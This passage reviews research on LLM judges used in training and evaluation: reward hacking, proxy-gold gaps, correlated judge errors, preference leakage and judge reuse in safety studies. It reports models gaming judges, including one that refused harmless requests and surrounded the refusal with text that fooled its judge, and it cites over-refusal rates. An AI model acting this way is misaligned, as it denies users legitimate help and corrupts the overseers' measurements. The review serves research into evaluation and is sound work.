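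The panel's verdict without the rubric also reflects a set of preferences. The judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. Some of the reversal may therefore come from replacing one set of preferences with another. But all three models rated the trained responses lower on factual correctness, which matters in medicine whatever length one prefers. The overall decline was much smaller on HealthBench prompts, at 0.2 points.

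The panel and the strong training judge agreed closely on the rubric score throughout the run, so comparing their scores did not reveal that quality was falling.

### Falling reference scores on new benchmarks

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics and tested every 20 steps whether any gains carried over to separate benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge. The reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much to use.

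In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The difference between the two, which Yang and colleagues call the proxy–gold gap, widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

They also split the disagreements by direction. An overclaim is a criterion that the training judge credits and the reference judge rejects, and an underclaim is the reverse. At step 600 of the medical run, the figures were

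87.7% credited by training judge − 41.5% overclaims + 2.5% underclaims = 48.7% credited by reference judge

Random mistakes by the training judge wouldn't have been so one-sided. The judge also credited about four-fifths of the 51.3% of criteria that the reference judge considered unmet, so it could detect few of the remaining failures. This resembles the fall in sensitivity in the invented example with 1,000 responses, where training removed mostly the failures that the judge could catch.

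Yang and colleagues tried to make the training judge harder to exploit with rubric dropout, which ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then doesn't always earn a reward. Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average reference score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Scores still fell after their peak, but by less.

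The science results also show that comparing training methods with the training judge can be misleading. At step 600, that judge credited 89.5% of criteria for the ordinary model and 88.3% for the one trained with dropout. The reference judge credited 46.0% and 53.4%, respectively. A developer who had only the training judge would have narrowly favored the ordinary model, which was worse according to the reference judge.

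Yang and colleagues rely on the two scores moving in opposite directions, not on the size of the gap, because one judge may simply be stricter than the other. A constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The reference judge may have become harsher as the model's style changed, but the outputs suggest otherwise. Late in the science run, every response from the ordinary model reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. Nearly all of these results come from one training run per setting.

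### Planting a known mistake

Wang and colleagues planted a mistake in the training judge, so, unlike in the rubric experiments above, they knew in advance one mistake it would make. This let them measure the bias term in their formula for a judge's score. An ordinary judge graded each response, and a detector added 0.5 points if the response contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. The average gap between the scores with and without the bonus is therefore half the share of responses that contain the feature, so a gap of 0.4 means that 80% of responses have it.

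A 4-billion-parameter model was trained in eight settings, with each of the four features tested on both health questions and instruction-following tasks. In six of these, the model learned to exploit the bonus while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. The time this took varied widely. On health questions, the model began exploiting blessings around step 68, but self-praise only at step 460. Features that already tended to appear in good responses spread early, probably because training reinforced them along with those responses.

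In the other two settings the model never exploited the bonus, although the judge was just as biased. If Wang and colleagues had stopped every run at step 400, they would have found no exploitation of self-praise on either task and might have concluded that the judge wasn't biased toward it. So a small gap may mean only that the model hasn't yet learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Other benchmarks didn't reliably expose the damage. After training on instruction-following tasks with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on IFBench, a separate test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, with 10.5 compared with 8.5. A developer who used only Arena-Hard would therefore have picked the more damaged model. The Arena-Hard judge may have shared some of the planted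 preference.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for the start of reward hacking in training logs. They gave it the prompts, responses, rubrics and training scores, but not the score without the bonus. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average across the six runs, and by 82 steps in the worst case. Each run had only one planted mistake, which probably makes the task easier than it would be with an ordinary judge.

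### When the reference judge is misled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether a more careful training judge would solve the problem. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge, which scored responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores and serve as the training judges. Non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges wrote an analysis first, which most of them had learned to do from examples of the reference judge's reasoning.

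The models trained on non-reasoning judges behaved like those of Gao and colleagues. Most of them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while the reference score rose and then fell. With larger judges, the reference score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the fall either.

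With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. The reference score improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. On the scores alone, this would be an excellent result, because the gain also appeared on new prompts graded by a separate and much larger judge.

When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the model had learned to mislead the judge. It refused harmless requests and surrounded the refusal with text that led the judge to treat it as correct. One model did this in all of the more than 100 examples they checked. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times, including warnings about this specific behavior, but the judge still gave the responses high scores.

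The method also worked on a judge that had not been used in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from an older Gemini model. The benchmark's prompts and grading format also differed from those in the experiment. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained by Liu and colleagues scored 89.6%, higher than much larger models such as Gemini 2.5, which scored 85.2%. The Llama model scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's "hard prompts", but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses scored 86.2% on those and 90.8% on creative writing.

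How well a training judge agreed with the reference judge beforehand did not predict what would happen in training:

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge before training (100 = perfect) | Result for the models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Reference score rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Reference score rose, then fell |
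| Reasoning, 8 billion, without the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, with the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High reference score, by misleading the judge |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, with the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High reference score, by misleading the judge |

The judge with the highest agreement led to ordinary reward hacking, and the one with the lowest led to very high reference scores. Judges that learned the reference judge's reasoning probably also picked up its weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one worked on the other. That would fit the failure of the reasoning judges trained without those examples. It doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was also fooled, but OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and the reference judge, and judges often share mistakes even without a common developer.

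Gao and colleagues anticipated this in 2022, when they wrote that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge and that their formulas might fail once models could. An 8-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, was later able to manipulate one.

### What a gap between judges proves

Each judge's score is true quality plus that judge's own error, apart from sampling noise. Over a training run, therefore,

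growth in gap = growth in training judge's error − growth in reference judge's error

The model's true quality cancels out when one judge's score is subtracted from the other's, so a growing gap between the scores means that at least one judge's error has changed. The change is probably in the training judge's error, because the model was optimized against that judge. The evidence for this is stronger when the reference judge's score falls, and stronger still when human readers can see what went wrong, as with the placeholder lists in the science run. A gap that existed before training is much weaker evidence, since it may only reflect different standards.

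If the gap doesn't grow, the two errors have changed by the same amount, which could be zero or very large. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, both were large. Agreement between judges is therefore good evidence of improvement only if there is reason to think their mistakes differ.

Shared mistakes can also make a real gap look too small. In the invented example with 1,000 responses, training created 50 unsafe responses that the training judge missed, which added 5 percentage points to its error. If a reference judge had reported the same 18% unsafe rate before training but caught 20 of those 50 afterwards, it would report 2.9%, compared with the training judge's 0.9% and the true rate of 7.9%. The gap between the judges would show only 2 of the 5 added points.

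These experiments are good evidence that training can greatly inflate a judge's score, but they mostly measure the quality of answers, not their safety. In the medical rubrics used by Mahmoud and colleagues, safety disclaimers carried about 8% of the weight. During training with the strong judge, the share of disclaimer criteria the model met rose from 26% to 60%. The panel's safety rating without the rubric fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61 out of 7, so it does not show that the added disclaimers made the advice safer.

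The inflation could be much larger or smaller for models trained mainly to be safe. A safety judge often gives one yes-or-no verdict instead of checking dozens of criteria, so the model has fewer small judging mistakes to exploit, but each one raises its score more. Refusing is also an easy way to earn a good safety score. The model that refused harmless requests would probably have done very well on a test of only harmful ones, and no reference judge would have given it a lower score, because refusing is the right answer to every question on such a test.

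## Measured agreement in error between judges

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reference judge exposed the training judge's mistakes. A second judge can do this only if it doesn't share those mistakes. Several research groups have measured how much judges' mistakes overlap, and which judges have the most mistakes in common.

### Two judges that each miss 10%

Suppose that 1,000 responses are all unsafe and that each of two judges, A and B, misses 100 of them. If their mistakes are independent, B is no more likely to miss a response because A missed it, so B misses about 10 of A's 100, and both judges miss about 1% of the responses. If the judges have exactly the same weaknesses, both miss the same 100 responses, or 10%. Each judge's accuracy is the same in both cases, so we can't use accuracy to tell the two cases apart.

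The error correlation, ρ, shows where a pair of judges falls between these extremes. To calculate it, write 1 for each response that a judge misses and 0 for each one it catches, then take the ordinary correlation between the two judges' lists. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to divide joint mistakes into two parts:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

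Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' miss rates. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by the correlation ρ between their misses. When each judge misses 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Error correlation | Both judges miss | Of A's 100 misses, B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 68 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

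Even a correlation of 0.25 more than triples the joint misses. The judges' individual miss rates also limit the joint miss rate. It can't exceed the better judge's miss rate, and if each judge misses 80% of cases, at least 60% must be missed by both.

Simple agreement between judges is a poor guide to whether they make the same mistakes. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of safe-or-unsafe verdicts even if their mistakes are independent, because both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%.

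### Higher scores for similar models

Error consistency, an older measure from image recognition, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two 90% accurate judges agreed on 91% of verdicts, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For judges with equal error rates, this similarity equals ρ.

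*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts the measure to multiple-choice questions. The adapted measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability a model gives each option, not just its top choice. Observed agreement is therefore the chance that two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

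The team gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions in both multiple-choice and open form. It used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the open answers right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, and the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84.

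That figure overstates the favoritism, because accurate models deserve higher scores and tend to resemble capable judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The remaining bias could still reverse a ranking. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

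Shared wrong answers are one way such a bias can arise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the average pair gave the same wrong answer to 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if each had picked one of the three wrong options at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions both got wrong.

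Some agreement above the rate expected from random picking is unsurprising, since some wrong options would tempt any reader. Where the answer key is mistaken, accurate models will also agree on an answer that counts as wrong. But these explanations don't obviously account for the effect of a shared developer, which raised agreement by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller one. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies and architectures, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend. Two of the best available judges may therefore make unusually similar mistakes.

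Suppose a judge marks a model's answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. Of 100 questions, the judge gets 80 right, the model gets 60 right, and both are right on 55, so both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer to nine of those, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 of the model's answers correct, four too many. If the model grades the judge the same way, it also marks 64 correct, but the true number is 80.

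Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Mistakes that a judge shares with a model can therefore make the model appear to improve when it hasn't. They can also hide real improvement, particularly when the model has become more accurate than the judge.

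### Training on text from the judge's relatives

Li and colleagues trained models themselves to test whether using a related model in training causes the bias, which comparisons of finished models can't show. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned copies of two small open models on each set of responses. The three large models, or "teachers", then judged the resulting "students" against each other.

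The preference leakage score measures how much better students do when their own teacher is the judge. If a student wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher judging and 40% with its rival's teacher judging, its average is 50%, and the first figure is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. Li and colleagues calculated it for the three kinds of relatedness they had defined:

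| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data writer learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The data writer learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

A score of 23.6% means that a student wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% with the other judge. Putting another model between the judge and the student made little difference, so a developer can't avoid the problem by having a model derived from the judge write the data.

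All five figures come from one student model and one pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with the other. The score compares the judges with each other, so a preference they shared would cancel out, and these results don't prove that the two judges were fair.

Style seems to account for much of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A small classifier identified the teacher correctly 82% of the time, but the judges did no better than guessing when asked to recognize their own students' answers, so a judge can evidently favor features that it doesn't recognize as its own.

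Most training judges have less influence on a model than a teacher whose text the model copies. When the teachers only picked the better of two responses and the students trained on those picks, the score was lower, at 5.2%. This setup is closer to ordinary judge reuse, so 5.2% is probably the better guide to a single round of preference training. Li and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which can apply the judge's preferences over thousands of updates.

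### Where agreement checks fail

Developers often treat agreement between two judges as a sign that a verdict is right. To test this assumption, Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models from five families whether fixed claims were true. After adjusting for the models' general tendency to answer yes, they found that the average pair accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time. The models' individual error rates accounted for 9.3 points of this, and correlation between their errors added 4.0.

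They also used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Joint acceptance of false claims fell to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce joint acceptance of false claims. With one type of probe, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance also depends on each judge's own error rate, and a judge from another family may make more mistakes.

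This is compatible with the large effects of relatedness that Li and colleagues found. Their scores were largest for the same model or its descendant, and already small for different series within one family. They also measured preferences between answers, which style affects more than it affects judgments of whether a claim is true. Avoiding the training judge and its descendants therefore seems worthwhile, but the fact that a second judge comes from a different company is weak evidence of independence.

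Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that can reveal some shared errors without human labels. It gives each model a claim and, separately, its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error.

The check misses errors when the models are wrong but consistent. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of true and false claims. They both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds those six contradictions but misses the other four errors, because at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their answers look the same as confident agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that one can't tell from unlabelled verdicts how often this happens, because swapping which claim is true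 would leave every verdict unchanged.

In experiments, the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, and the check could establish only 2% to 11% without labels. A safety version might have the judge answer whether a response is safe and, separately, whether it is unsafe. This would detect a judge that gives inconsistent answers, but not two judges that both consistently pass harmful advice written as fiction.

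Judges built in different ways can also make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no reasoning. They checked how three language-model judges had answered the rating-scale items on which each decision model was most confidently wrong. For Jev, 96.0% of the language-model judges' answers repeated the decision model's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

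Some of these verdicts may have been wrongly counted as errors. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges also agreed more with one another than with the human labels on every rating scale, which could mean that the judges shared a bias or that the raters followed conventions missing from the written rubric. In either case, a developer who compared the judges only with one another would have overestimated how well they matched people. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that pooling the judges' verdicts gave no clear gain over the best single judge.

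### Safety judges and the definition of safety

Safety judges may also agree with each other because much of what they count as unsafe seems to come from their training rather than their instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges a written safety policy and then changed it. Under one new version, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a harmful topic counted as unsafe.

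On 779 prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed about 5% on average. Removing the original policy barely affected their accuracy, so they had probably been applying something close to it already.

The judges could follow the new rules, but they tended to keep their existing boundary between safe and unsafe. When the team kept the same rules but asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most could also follow an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The judges could use new facts as well. On a separate set of prompts containing recent slang, explaining the terms improved their scores by about 10%.

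A developer who uses the same model as the judge in training and in measurement, but under different safety policies, could therefore be applying nearly the same standard twice. Even two unrelated judges may depart from a company's policy in the same direction if that policy differs from the usual one. Alloula and colleagues didn't measure how often the 13 judges made the same mistakes, so their results suggest this risk but don't show how large it is.

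The Chinese benchmark in *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. It disguises 538 risky queries in 21 ways, for example by splitting up the text or asking for the answer in code. Four language models answered the disguised queries, and seven safety judges labelled the 35,508 responses.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Safe responses flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
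| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 45.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 60.2% | 14.9% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show these differences. WildGuard judged about 82% of the responses correctly and YuFeng-XGuard about 83%, but YuFeng-XGuard caught almost three times as many unsafe ones. Two judges could therefore often disagree because one is stricter, yet still miss the same difficult cases.

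The clearest shared weakness involved acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a harmful message. The target models gave unsafe responses to most requests for one, but no judge caught more than 14% of those responses. Since each judge missed at least 86% of them, any two of the seven judges must both have missed at least about 72%.

The reference labels came partly from language models. Three models labelled every response, a fourth reviewed the cases where they disagreed, and experts checked samples, including 20% of the cases where all three had agreed. An error common to the three models could therefore have ended up in the reference labels. The policy was also strict enough that even a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking counted as unsafe, so some of the judges' "misses" reflect different standards. A difference in standards seems less likely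 to explain the results on acrostics, where every judge failed on nearly everything.

### Search engines that use their own grader

In search evaluation, the same judge can easily both order a system's results and evaluate them. To compare search systems, assessors grade how relevant each returned passage is, and a system scores better if it puts relevant passages near the top. A language model can supply these grades, and it can also sort a system's results by the same grades before the evaluation, much as best-of-n sampling uses a judge to pick a response.

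The case for using language models as graders is that they usually rank systems much as people do, even when they disagree with people about single documents. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews studies that found this for several measures, though not for all. At TREC 2024, a public search evaluation, the judge UMBRELA's ranking of 75 systems agreed with the human assessors' ranking at a Kendall's τ of 0.89. This statistic is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

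Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reordered each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new rankings with the same grades and with human ones. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. Using UMBRELA for both ranking and scoring doesn't explain all of this gap, because its grades sometimes produced higher scores before the reordering too. One system had scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 with human ones.

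Agreement on the ranking also fell:

| Systems compared | Kendall's τ, original results | Kendall's τ, results sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top 20, agreement was already mediocre and fell only a little further. For the ten best systems after sorting, τ was 0.38. For the five best it was −0.40, so UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. This last figure comes from too small a sample to mean much, since people had graded only 27 queries. Sorting by one set of grades also makes systems more alike, which would make them harder for anyone to rank.

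Human assessors nevertheless rated the sorted results as better. In one real entry, reordering a baseline system's results with a language model raised the system from ninth to fourth place in the human ranking. Another entry, designed to exploit automatic grading, came fifth in the automatic ranking and 28th in the human one. Using a judge inside a system can therefore improve the system, but the same judge can't be used to measure by how much.

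In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to systems that write reports with citations. Human assessors had listed the facts that a good report on each of 19 topics should contain. A language-model judge checked whether a report covered those facts and whether its citations supported its sentences. The team gave their own system, Crucible, different amounts of inside information about this evaluation.

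When Crucible used the judge's own prompt to remove badly supported sentences, its citation score rose by 18% to 20%. When it was also given the list of expected facts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures. The second result is mostly due to the leaked list, and Dietz and colleagues don't regard it as a real achievement. But they point out that a system might predict many of the expected facts without seeing the list, especially if a language model helped to write it.

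In results from TREC 2025, the judge lost its ability to compare systems. Filtering with the judge's prompt raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and every filtered version scored at least 0.97. In a separate TREC task where people checked the citations, the methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the human checks could still separate methods that the judge scored as equally good. As with UMBRELA, the filter had some real benefit. When the team compared two of their reports by hand, they disagreed about which had more relevant facts, but one member found the filtered report's citations more faithful, and the team recommends the filter for future systems.

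*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) argues from results like these that a judge's validation expires. Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then build the judge into new systems because it improves them. The original validation covered few systems built this way, so it no longer shows that the judge can rank current systems. A leaderboard may then reward systems for imitating the judge. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a keyword-search method, which would give BM25 a perfect score.

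Dietz is skeptical of technical fixes such as a panel of judges or a set of varied prompts, because developers can build these into their systems too. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a shorter article on the same argument, adds that judges from different model families still share training text. Dietz concludes that each round of evaluation needs new human judgments of the current systems.

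The argument is strongest for public leaderboards, where nobody controls which judges the competitors use. A single developer can keep one judge out of training. Optimization can partly target human judgment too, since reward models learn to imitate it from labels. Having people make fresh judgments of the new system's outputs protects the human check.

### Overlap before and after training

Most of these studies measured mistakes on outputs that nobody had optimized against the judges. The exceptions are the students in the experiment by Li and colleagues and the reordered search results, but neither involved a long training run against a judge's scores. So although the correlations are useful for choosing a second judge, they don't predict how much a training run will inflate a score.

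Training also changes which of a judge's mistakes matter. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 responses, the training judge missed 20 unsafe responses from the start, and training produced 50 more that it missed. Suppose a second judge misses 10% of unsafe responses, and its errors were independent of the training judge's before training. It should catch about 18 of the original 20. Its earlier record can't be used to estimate how many of the 50 new ones it would catch, because responses like those were rare or absent when the correlation was measured.

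## How published safety studies grade models trained on a judge

To check a particular safety result, researchers need a different judge to grade the trained model itself. Four papers from 2026 give enough detail to show what this check would change.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained chat models to resist attacks that unfold over several messages. *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) taught models to stop and correct themselves partway through a harmful answer. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied models that act through software tools. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had AI agents search for training methods that make other models safer. These papers aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common judge reuse is.

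| Study | Training judge | Measuring judge | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowDefend, rule version | A rule that checks the model's stated decision | gpt-5-mini | No known link |
| ShallowDefend, classifier version | HarmBench-13B | gpt-5-mini | No known link |
| Plaut | Qwen 3 32B or GPT-5 mini | The other of the two | Grading instructions |
| Chen and colleagues, small models | Three to five benchmarks per safety failure | A separate audit called Petri | The target behavior |
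| Chen and colleagues, Claude checkpoint | Petri | Petri | Everything |
| REFLECTOR | HarmBench classifier and GPT-OSS-120B | The same pair | Everything |

### A rule and a classifier as training judges

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. Ma and colleagues had the model begin every reply with one line about the user's intent and another with its decision, COMPLY or REFUSE. They then trained two versions of the model with reinforcement learning.

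The rule version grades without a model. The researchers built each training conversation from a request they knew to be harmful or harmless, so they knew the right decision. The reward is 1 if the model's decision in the last turn is right and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise. In the classifier version, HarmBench-13B, a classifier released with the HarmBench safety benchmark, scores the last reply and gives a 1 if it is safe. This version also allows a third decision, SAFE-REDIRECT, so the two versions differ in more than the reward.

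Models can exploit a rule too. If the rule didn't require a reply after REFUSE, a model could get the maximum score on harmful conversations by writing only that word. When the team capped only the total length of a conversation, the model wrote long replies to the easy early messages and left no room for the difficult last one. Capping each turn stopped this. A model could still write REFUSE and then help the attacker, since the rule doesn't depend on the content of the reply. The team relied on outside judges, who saw only the reply, to catch that.

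For the main results, gpt-5-mini graded replies to 3,738 conversations from five test sets. The table gives the average share it judged safe:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Best competing defense | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Trained with the rule | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| Trained with the classifier | 92.9% | 87.6% |

Both versions also refused harmless requests more often. On XSTest, a test of excessive caution, the refusal rate for Llama rose from 10% to 20% with the rule and 22% with the classifier. For Qwen3, it rose from 7% to 26% with the rule and 17% with the classifier.

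### Five more judges for ShallowDefend

Ma and colleagues then had five more judges grade the replies: gpt-oss-20b, StrongREJECT, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and HarmBench-13B. With five test sets, that makes 25 comparisons for each model.

On Qwen3-8B, the rule-trained version came first or second in all 25 rankings. The team reports that the classifier-trained version fell outside the top two in 9, but their published scores show this in only 7, or 8 if the rankings include untrained models given the same instructions. Five of the 7 are on MHJ, a set of attacks written by people, where the classifier-trained version came third or fourth with every judge.

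The paper describes all five judges as held out from training. That is true for the rule-trained version, but HarmBench-13B supplied the reward for the classifier-trained one. On Qwen3-8B, the classifier-trained version beat the rule-trained one in only one comparison, which HarmBench-13B also graded. The scores were 96.9% and 96.4%, too close to mean much.

The published scores allow a better test of whether HarmBench-13B overrates the model it trained. If training inflated its scores, HarmBench-13B should show a larger gain than the judges not used in training. The table below shows each judge's gain for the classifier-trained version over the untrained model under the same instructions, averaged over the five test sets. The last column compares the trained version with each judge's highest-rated competing defense.

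| Judge | Gain on Llama (points) | Gain on Qwen3 (points) | Lead over best competitor on Qwen3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 32.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8 | 13.4 | 1.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 29.2 | 11.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.1 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 33.9 | 18.4 | −1.7 |
| HarmBench-13B (training judge) | 29.6 | 13.5 | 2.8 |

The gains measured by HarmBench-13B are close to the average for the other five judges, which is 28.7 points on Llama and 13.4 on Qwen3. So there is no clear sign that the model learned to exploit this judge. One possible reason is that training mostly taught the model to refuse, and every judge can recognize a plain refusal. This comparison would miss a mistake that all six judges share, because it would inflate all six gains. Llama Guard 3 also had little room to show improvement on Qwen3, because it passed 87% of the untrained model's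 replies.

The lead over competing defenses is less secure. It is largest with the training judge, but only by 0.1 points. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, two competitors score better. Ma and colleagues say that the classifier-trained version and the strongest competitor on Qwen3 should be treated as comparable.

Which reward worked better depended on the model being trained, not the judge. All six judges rated the classifier-trained version of Llama better, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and the rule-trained version of Qwen3 better, by 1.7 to 7.9 points. Two researchers who each tested a different one of these models could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, even if both had used all six judges.

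The result in the paper that varies most with the judge is for X-Boundary, a competing method that changes how a model represents harmful content internally. With gpt-5-mini as the judge, X-Boundary raised Llama's average from 59.9% to 86.3%. With Qwen3Guard, the average fell from 62.0% to 59.6%, and with Llama Guard 3 it rose by less than a point. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Judge reuse is an unlikely cause because none of these judges was used to train the X-Boundary model, so a result can depend heavily on the judge even without reuse.

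### Two evaluators that swap roles

Plaut used two judges and never had a judge grade a model trained on that judge's labels. The study used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a model works with simulated tools. In one task, the user asks the model to increase a patient's dose of medicine but doesn't say by how much. The safe response is to ask or look for guidance rather than guess.

Plaut ran 27 model setups on every task and had both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini score each attempt for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. For each judge, Plaut built a separate training set from pairs of attempts whose scores differed by at least 2. Plaut then trained four small models on the pairs from half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. Each judge graded the models trained on the other judge's labels. Plaut wanted the models to learn general notions of safety and "not just the quirks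 of a particular evaluator".

The main question was whether safety training survives later training for helpfulness. Plaut measured this as

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A value of 0 would mean that the helpfulness training had completely undone the safety training. The average was 84%. Plaut's tables also give the scores separately for each judge. These are the averages for the four models, with the setting that let training change them more:

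| Average safety score (0 to 3) | Labels from GPT-5 mini, graded by Qwen 3 32B | Labels from Qwen 3 32B, graded by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 1.57 | 1.13 |
| Helpfulness training only | 1.82 | 1.14 |
| Safety training only | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.55 | 1.94 |
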